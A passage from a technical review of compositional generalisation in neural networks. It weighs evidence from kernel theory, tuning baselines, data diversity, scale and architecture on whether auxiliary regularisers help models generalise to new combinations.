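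Lippl and Stachenfeld tested a larger version in which each feature had six values. When they left out every combination of the "blue circle" type, the question alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Each kernel model scored either 100% or 0% on the new combinations. To succeed, a model needed a representation that gave pairs of components enough weight relative to single components. In a random network, this relative weight depends on the depth and the activation function. When they left out fewer combinations, the question predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of representations succeeded.

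Changing the training data can therefore take the same representation from complete failure to complete success. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity explains why studies of disentangled representations disagree so much. This sensitivity is also a reason to test a regulariser on several training splits, because the result on one split may depend on whether it contains a shortcut.

### Checks on deeper networks

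The theory assumes a fixed representation, so it may not apply to networks trained in the usual way, whose representations change during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested convolutional networks on pairs and triples of handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on small photographs. Each category of image stood for one symbol, question or feature value. The networks could have learned any way of combining these components, but adding up one value for each component and each combination seen in training predicted their answers on new combinations well.

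On addition, the networks' answers to new pairs were compressed in the way the theory predicts, though the pattern was noisier for residual networks and vision transformers. Larger training sets generally reduced the compression. When the researchers moved the digits further apart, s rose in an intermediate layer of the convolutional networks and their answers came closer to the true totals. Accuracy on familiar pairs did not change systematically, so easier digit recognition does not explain the improvement. Because the researchers controlled the distance, the experiment shows that distance affects the answers, but it may do so through something other than s. The effect was much weaker in vision transformers.

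On the context-dependent task, all three types of network scored above chance when training left out only some of the critical combinations, and below chance when it left out all of them. Scores below chance are consistent with the shortcut but not with guessing.

The agreement is only qualitative. In the convolutional networks, s changed substantially during training, and its starting value did not accurately predict the amount of compression. The theory fit 1,800 disentangled image models from earlier research less well. Their average behaviour was still close to a sum, and none could generalise systematically on transitive equivalence. But models with a higher s did not have lower error on addition, possibly because similarities in the disentangled models departed considerably from the definition. A regulariser that only partly achieved its target might likewise improve a network's score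 on the measure without a predictable gain.

### When generalisation requires linear, orthogonal factors

Uselis and colleagues start from the other end. They assume that generalisation succeeds and ask what the representation must then look like. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The encoder is fixed. Gradient descent with cross-entropy trains only a linear classifier for each concept, such as colour.
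- Each concept has two values, such as red and blue.
- The classifiers get every combination right after training on any set from a specified family. The family can be all sets with just over half of the combinations. It can also be all sets with one anchor combination and the combinations that differ from it in a single concept.
- Retraining on a different set from the family leaves the predicted probabilities for every input unchanged. They call this stability.

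Three concepts with two values each give eight combinations. An anchored set might contain a small red circle, a large red circle, a small blue circle and a small red square.

Under the theorem, each concept must then contribute its own fixed vector to the representation, and the vectors for changes in different concepts must be perpendicular. For instance, changing red to blue shifts every object's representation by the same vector, which is perpendicular to the shift from circle to square.

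The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on this loss converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which lies halfway between the nearest points of the two classes. In the example, the small blue circle is the only blue object, so it must lie on the edge of the margin. With a different anchor, another object is the only one of its colour. Stability keeps the boundary in the same place, so every object must lie on the edge of the margin, whatever its shape or size.

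The next step shows that the red point nearest to the small blue circle is the small red circle, which differs from it only in colour. The line between them crosses the margin at right angles. The boundary is the same for every such pair, so the shift from red to blue is also the same, which gives the fixed vector. Changing the shape doesn't change the colour score, so the shift between shapes must be parallel to the colour boundary and therefore perpendicular to the shift from red to blue.

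Real encoders meet these conditions only partly. Additive factors leave about half of the variation in the pretrained encoders unexplained. The conditions also require the cosine between shifts in different concepts to be zero. Its average absolute value was about 0.09 to 0.12 in the pretrained encoders, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialised encoder and about 0.03 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions. Pretraining therefore seems to bring the factors closer to right angles, but not completely.

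### Why a necessary property can be a poor training target

In the same setting, Uselis and colleagues prove that linear, perpendicular factors are also sufficient for generalisation. There are several problems with using such factors as a regulariser's target, although this result makes them look ideal.

Classifiers can answer correctly without this structure. Suppose an encoder places a red circle at (0, 0), a blue circle at (1, 0), a red square at (0, 1) and a blue square at (1.2, 1). If the factors were additive, the blue square would be at (1, 1). Widest-margin classifiers trained on any three of these objects still identify the colour and shape of the fourth correctly. The example violates only stability, because the colour boundary is at 0.5 on the horizontal axis after training without the blue square and at 0.6 after training without the blue circle.

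Lippl and Stachenfeld worked out a small case that leads to the same conclusion. A kernel model learns to name one attribute from three of the four combinations. If its score on the training items is 1, its score on the fourth is 2s² / (1 − 2s²). That score is 1 for factored vectors (s = 0.5) and 0.47 when s = 0.4. The answer is correct in both cases, but the model has less room for error when s is lower.

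A penalty for departing from additive factors may also have no effect. Any three vectors for a red circle, a blue circle and a red square fit an additive formula exactly, because the difference between the circles can be the shift for colour and the difference between the red objects can be the shift for shape. The penalty on these three is therefore always zero, and the encoder can still map the blue square to any vector. The same holds for an anchored set with any number of concepts.

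The theorem also concerns classifiers trained repeatedly on a finished encoder, while a regulariser changes how the encoder learns. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that real encoders are trained once, on one dataset, and leave the effect of this difference open.

Whether additive factors suffice also depends on the task. They are enough for naming each concept separately, which is the task the theorem covers. A linear readout of purely additive factors can't solve the context-dependent task or judge equivalence, so a regulariser that made the last layer purely additive could make a network worse at both. An encoder also can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions, so someone must decide which concepts get them.

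### Networks that learn their features

The kernel theory's largest omission is that ordinary networks change their hidden states during training, which allows some of them to solve tasks that the theory rules out. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with one hidden layer on transitive equivalence. The networks failed on new pairs when their starting weights were large, which keeps the hidden states nearly fixed, but generalised correctly when the starting weights were very small.

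The successful networks reused hidden units. A unit that responded to the pair A and B also responded to B and C, because its weights were the same for all members of the group. It therefore responded to the new pair A and C too. Convolutional networks could do something similar with images of digits. They did not generalise at all when the two digits lay on top of each other, but improved as the digits moved apart.

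This solution does not meet the definition of a compositionally structured representation. The hidden layer represents A and C similarly, so the similarity of two inputs no longer depends only on how many components they share. A regulariser that enforced the definition in that layer would penalise the features that make generalisation possible.

Learning features doesn't remove every failure. The same kind of network still relied on the shortcut in the context-dependent task when training left out all the critical combinations. Such networks added new values perfectly when those values lay between the reference values, but gave compressed answers when the only reference symbol was zero.

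*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) analyses linear networks that learn their representations. Each entity has a learned position and each relation has a learned shift. Training on a fact makes the first entity's position plus the relation's shift equal the second entity's position. Relation z is always equivalent to relation x followed by relation y, so the shifts should satisfy r_z = r_x + r_y, but the network has to learn this from the facts.

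Suppose x leads from A to B with a shift of 1, and y leads from B to C with a shift of 2. The only fact about z is that it leads from D to E, and D and E appear in no other facts. The shift for z could then be 3, 10 or anything else, because the positions of D and E can change to fit it. More training on the same facts can't determine the shift, but adding the fact that z leads from A to C fixes it at 3.

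Rydel tested this in 200 artificial worlds for each of three network depths. The table shows the networks' accuracy on withheld facts after Rydel added one linking fact and trained them for another 2,000 passes through the data. It also shows the accuracy of the same networks when trained further without the linking fact.

| Depth | With the linking fact | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.4% | 10.9% |
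| 2 | 100.0% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 2.6% |

These networks combine vectors by addition from the start, but they still fail when the training facts do not determine the values. A regulariser that penalised the difference between r_z and r_x + r_y would also determine the values, but its designer would already have to know the rule.

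## Structure that comes from data, scale and long training without a regulariser

In Rydel's linear networks, adding one fact supplied the missing value without an extra loss term. Larger networks can also develop compositional structure, and handle new combinations better, after changes to their training settings, objective, data or size. A regulariser is worth using only if it improves on what these changes achieve or achieves the same thing with fewer resources. Published comparisons often don't show whether it does, because the unregularised network they use is weaker than it needs to be.

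### How far tuning alone moved the scores

Kim and Linzen's transformer scored 35% on new combinations in COGS. A year later, *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) raised the score to 81% with no auxiliary loss and no new data. The best published result at the time was 83%.

Most of the gain came from longer training. Kim and Linzen had ended training once the network stopped improving on a validation set of familiar kinds of sentence. Almost any reasonable network gets close to 100% on such sentences, so this rule ends training without measuring how well the network handles new combinations. When Csordás and colleagues removed only this rule from the original code, accuracy rose to 65%. The rest of the gain came from details such as the learning rate and the relative size of the word and position vectors. The original set-up was also so unstable that changing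 its random seed from 1 to 2 lowered the accuracy to 2.5%.

They tuned transformers on other tests too, including PCFG, a set of instructions for editing lists, and CFQ, in which a network turns questions into database queries:

| Test | Earlier transformer | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG, longer instructions | 50% | 85% |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72% | 96% |
| SCAN, training on up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
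| SCAN, training on up to 22 actions (the standard length test) | 0% | 20% |
| CFQ, maximum-compound-divergence splits | 19% | 20% |

The SCAN gains came mainly from giving the network the distance between words instead of each word's position in the sequence. Most of these datasets have no validation set of new combinations, so Csordás and colleagues analysed their settings on the test set, and the tuned scores may be slightly too high.

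A regulariser that raised COGS accuracy from 35% to 65% would thus do no better than removing early stopping. A regulariser can also delay early stopping, in which case part of its apparent benefit comes from extra training. An and Du stopped their runs on validation loss, so this could have happened in their experiment.

Weak baselines don't explain every gain. Jiang and Bansal's counters raised accuracy on SCAN's standard length test from 0% to 100%, while tuning reached 20%. The counters' other large gains were on SCAN splits that follow the same principle as the CFQ splits, where tuning barely helped.

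### Long training and the choice of objective

Early stopping has also hidden what plain transformers can learn about grammar. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used question formation and tense inflection, the two artificial tasks on which Nandi and colleagues later tested TreeReg. Earlier studies had stopped training when accuracy levelled off on sentences like those in the training data, and concluded that transformers learn a rule based on word order instead of the correct one, which depends on the parse tree.

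Murty and colleagues kept training for 300,000 steps. Between the early stopping point and the end, average accuracy on the test sentences rose from just under 40% to just under 90% on question formation, and from just under 50% to just under 80% on tense inflection. They call this structural grokking, because "grokking" means generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Most of the ten seeds succeeded at an intermediate depth, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely did.

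They also computed the tree score from their earlier work on tree projections. It rose during training at every depth and was highest at the depth that generalised best. The trees moved closer to the correct parses in all the networks, including those that failed the test. So tree-shaped computation can develop without a parser or an added loss, although this comparison of a few depths can't show that it caused the generalisation.

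Long training alone is not enough for good generalisation. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks. One was language modelling, which trains the model to predict every word of an example, including the sentence it has to transform. The other four count only errors on the answer, or on part of it. All five gave nearly perfect accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence, but only language modelling generalised well on every task.

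On question formation, the language models averaged about 75% over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%. Ahuja and colleagues varied the depth, width and number of attention heads of models trained with the other objectives, and the best result was 60%. A small recurrent network also learned the correct rule when trained as a language model, but not when trained only to produce the answer.

Predicting the input sentence adds a loss term, but this term needs no labels and specifies no structure. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that it helps because a grammar with phrases is often the simplest description of whole sentences, even when a rule based on word order is the simplest way to produce the answer. To test this, they compared grammars on simplicity and fit to the data. Transformers tended to learn the correct rule when the grammar with phrases did better on this comparison, and failed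 to learn it in a case where that grammar did not.

These results make TreeReg's gains on the two tasks look smaller. Ahuja and colleagues' plain language models averaged about 75% on each task, far above Nandi and colleagues' plain networks. Measured against that 75%, TreeReg's gains would be about 25 points on question formation and 15 on tense inflection, instead of 57 and 43. The studies used networks of different depths on question formation and differed in other settings, so this can't replace a matched comparison, but it shows how much the size of the gain depends on the plain network.

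### What the training data must contain

Ahuja and colleagues also traced the slow learning to ambiguity in the data. In a language model that scored 30% on question formation after 15,000 training steps, they searched for subsets of attention heads that consistently followed one rule. One subset scored 100% and another 0%, so the network contained both rules. They then trained new networks on the original 100,000 examples plus 10,000 that fit only the correct rule. These networks generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and the researchers no longer found a subset that followed the wrong rule.

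Training examples can help a network learn a task without demonstrating it. Half of the question-formation data consists of sentences that the network only has to copy. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed these sentences and left the questions alone. The result depended on centre embedding, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". All 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule for questions when no copied sentence had centre embedding, but most learned it when every copied sentence did.

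They then kept the number of centre-embedded sentences at 50,000 and varied the number of distinct parse trees among them, which separates the effect of diversity from that of quantity. With fewer than five trees, the networks memorised the structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, accuracy on the test swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the correct rule. But when 99% of the copied sentences had no centre embedding, greater diversity in the remaining 1% made the networks settle on the wrong rule.

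Mixed data also made the outcome depend on the seed. Some runs never settled, and those that did finished at either 100% or 0%. An average over a few seeds depends heavily on how many happened to reach the right rule, so measuring a regulariser's effect on such a task requires many more seeds than the four in the TreeReg experiment.

#### Diversity in images

The clearest evidence linking diversity to additive structure comes from image models. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained networks to name two attributes of an image, such as colour and shape. Each attribute has n possible values, and each value appears in k combinations during training. With n = 3 and k = 2, training covers six of the nine combinations and the test uses the other three. In this setting, accuracy was near 100% on familiar combinations, but for handwritten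 digits it dropped by about 78% on new combinations.

Generalisation improved when they raised n and kept the dataset the same size, and also when they raised k. As the share of combinations in training grew, the networks went through three phases:

| Combinations in training | Attributes readable from the hidden states | Additive structure | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | less than 80% of the time | little | about chance |
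| 25–75% | almost always | emerging | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | almost always | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

In the last phase, the vectors for different attributes were also nearly perpendicular. Several regularisers aim for this structure, but here it came from the data alone. Because the experimenters controlled the share of combinations, the results show that diversity produces both the structure and the accuracy. It is unclear whether the structure itself produces the accuracy, since diversity could produce each separately. The accuracies are also biased upward, because the researchers picked each network's best checkpoint using the test set.

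The evidence that more data doesn't help is weaker than it seems. Quadrupling the number of images still left accuracy on new combinations 60–80% lower than on familiar ones, but this experiment used n = 3 and k = 1. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, a model can't learn whether "red" means the colour or the shape, however many such images it sees. More images might help when the combinations are more varied. *-CFQ* (2020) found that larger training sets kept reducing errors on new combinations in database queries, although the task remained hard at every size.

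The quantity and diversity of training data also changed together in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025). A robot's success on untrained commands fell from 85.1% to 29% when its vocabulary shrank from 17 words to 11. The robot trained on a third of the possible commands in both cases, which was 60 commands with the larger vocabulary and 16 with the smaller.

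#### Diversity of structures in COGS

Diversity may also explain why the networks in COGS handled familiar words in new places much better than familiar structures in new places. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point out that COGS has many nouns but few ways of building a noun phrase. They ignore the specific words when counting these ways, so "a cat" and "the mice" count as one, and "a cat on a mat" as another.

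Researchers added features such as adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to COGS and built more than a hundred variants of SCAN. Extra ways of building noun phrases helped networks understand phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects after seeing them only as objects. Across the variants, diversity was as closely related to success with new structures as to success with new placements of words. If these findings are right, a regulariser that helps with structures in the original COGS may be making up for a narrow dataset, and its benefit could disappear on a richer one.

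### What larger scale adds

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that a plain feedforward network generalised better to new tasks as the number of training tasks grew and, given enough of them, as the network itself grew. This seems to contradict the image study. They built families of tasks from a set of modules, each a matrix of weights. Each task adds up a few of these matrices to form a small network, and the feedforward network must reproduce that network's outputs from a description of the task. With 16 modules and up to three per task, R² on new tasks was at least 0.95 for all six ways of describing a task, including one that gave only a few examples of its inputs and outputs.

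The contradiction is mostly one of wording, because "scaling data" here means adding distinct tasks, which is close to what the image study calls diversity. The networks also failed when some modules never appeared in training or one group never appeared together with the rest, and they did noticeably worse when some modules were rare.

Redhardt and colleagues also explain why a larger network doesn't simply memorise more. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16 but 4,960 ways to choose three from 32, so doubling the modules makes a complete lookup table about nine times as large. They prove that a network can compose the modules using a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but they don't prove that training will produce such a network.

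In networks that generalised, a linear model could recover the modules of a task from the hidden states. Among networks that received the list of modules as input, those that failed to generalise had lost this information in their deeper layers, much as Liang and colleagues' decoder mixed up its coordinates. In four image generators, how well a linear model could recover this kind of structure accounted for 49–76% of the variation in success between types of prompt. None of these models was trained with a regulariser that rewarded linear recovery.

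#### Large pretrained models

Pretrained models show some of this structure too. Uselis and colleagues found that representations in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders are partly additive. One reason they are not fully additive may be gaps in their training data. LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, contains few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple".

Larger models are not always better at a given kind of composition. Dhar and colleagues compared base, larger and instruction-tuned versions of four language model families on three adjective-noun tests. Accuracy often fell with size and with instruction tuning on two of the tests and stayed fairly stable on the third. The families, which include LLaMA-2 and Gemma 2, are far behind current models, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems of late 2026.

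The benefit of a regulariser may shrink as the plain model improves, as it did when Nandi and colleagues applied TreeReg to a pretrained model, but it need not disappear. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that a method with auxiliary losses consistently beat plain fine-tuning on two sizes of CLIP and on SigLIP. The gains were smaller on SigLIP, possibly because the auxiliary losses suit CLIP's training objective better. Plain fine-tuning is a reasonable baseline, but the comparison doesn't show whether more varied fine-tuning data would have worked as well as the auxiliary losses.

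### Comparing methods on equal terms

Results on new combinations also depend on how new the combinations are. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes this with an index, c. Suppose objects have a size, a shape and a colour. If c = 2, a large red circle in the test set may share two attributes with some training object, such as a small red circle. A network that has learned "red circle" as a single unit can still succeed. If c = 1, some test objects share only one attribute with any training object, so the network must represent all three attributes separately.

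They trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets. Accuracy generally rose with c, even though the amount and variety of training data stayed the same. On two of the datasets, most models were almost perfect at higher values of c but performed poorly at c = 1. Earlier studies used different values of c, often without reporting them, so their scores are not comparable. A regulariser tested only at a high c may also have no room to improve on the plain network.

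Camposampiero and colleagues chose their checkpoints using familiar combinations held back from training, so their scores aren't biased upward like those in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* Two of their findings limit the case for plain training. Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not help, although longer training did help in the grammar experiments. This may be because their models were trained to classify, which was one of the objectives that failed for Ahuja and colleagues. Pretrained models also generally did worse than models trained from scratch, but in the earlier image study they did better. That study froze the pretrained networks and trained only a small classifier on top, whereas Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned them. Fine-tuning may have damaged useful features.

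Changing the architecture made a larger difference. The table shows accuracy at the strictest setting for a standard network (ResNet-18), a version with a separate first layer for each attribute, and a version with a separate network for each attribute.

| Network | Extra parameters | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 41.6 | 11.3 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Separate first layers | 6–16% | 54.0 | 66.2 | 43.9 | 54.3 |
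| Separate networks | 300–600% | 70.8 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 54.0 |

Separating only the first layer adds little overhead and no loss term, so it is a natural alternative to any regulariser meant to keep attributes apart. Architecture can also make a model favour nested structure. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) reports that transformers with attention based on a stack, a memory suited to nested phrases, learned hierarchical rules more often than standard transformers. The advantage varied between tasks and was clearest on question formation.

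### Whether a regulariser can save data or training time

A defender of regularisers can accept all these results and reply that a network might reach the same structure sooner, or from fewer examples, with an added loss. The image experiments leave room for this. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh prove that if a network's representations are already additive, two combinations per value can be enough to classify all the others correctly. Suppose training includes a red square, a blue square and a blue triangle. The vector for a red triangle is then

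red triangle = red square − blue square + blue triangle

Networks without a regulariser developed strongly additive representations only when trained on more than 75% of the combinations. A regulariser that produced these representations from fewer combinations could greatly reduce the data needed.

But a penalty on the training combinations can't do this when there are very few of them. Suppose there are two attributes with ten values each, and each combination has one average vector. An additive formula then has 19 free vectors, provided that shared values link all the training combinations. With two combinations per value, training supplies 20 vectors, so additivity imposes only one condition and the penalty can correct very little. With five per value, training supplies 50 vectors and additivity imposes 31 conditions. Above 75% coverage, the network develops the structure without a regulariser.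 A regulariser is therefore most likely to reduce the data needed at intermediate coverage, perhaps 30% to 70% of the combinations.

To test whether a regulariser reduces the number of combinations a network must see in training, researchers could train networks with and without it at each level of coverage, tune both equally and continue until accuracy on new combinations stops changing. They could then compare how many training combinations each kind of network needs to reach the same accuracy. If plain networks need 70 of the 100 combinations to reach 90% and regularised ones need 50, the regulariser reduces the number needed by 20. Repeating the test with a sham regulariser, which doesn't encourage the intended structure, would show whether the reduction depends on that structure.

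Savings in training time need a similar test. TreeReg cut the number of training steps about tenfold on question formation but hardly changed it on tense inflection. Producing its parses also takes resources, and Ahuja and colleagues got perfect generalisation within a few thousand steps by adding 10,000 unambiguous examples. A fair comparison would spend the same resources on extra or more varied examples for the plain network as on parses for TreeReg, and count the computing time for both.

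The saving is most likely to matter where varied data are hard to obtain, as with photographs of rare attribute-object pairs or commands that a physical robot must practise. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison with larger networks. Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers needed fewer training tasks than simpler networks, so a saving measured on a small feedforward network may not carry over to a large transformer.
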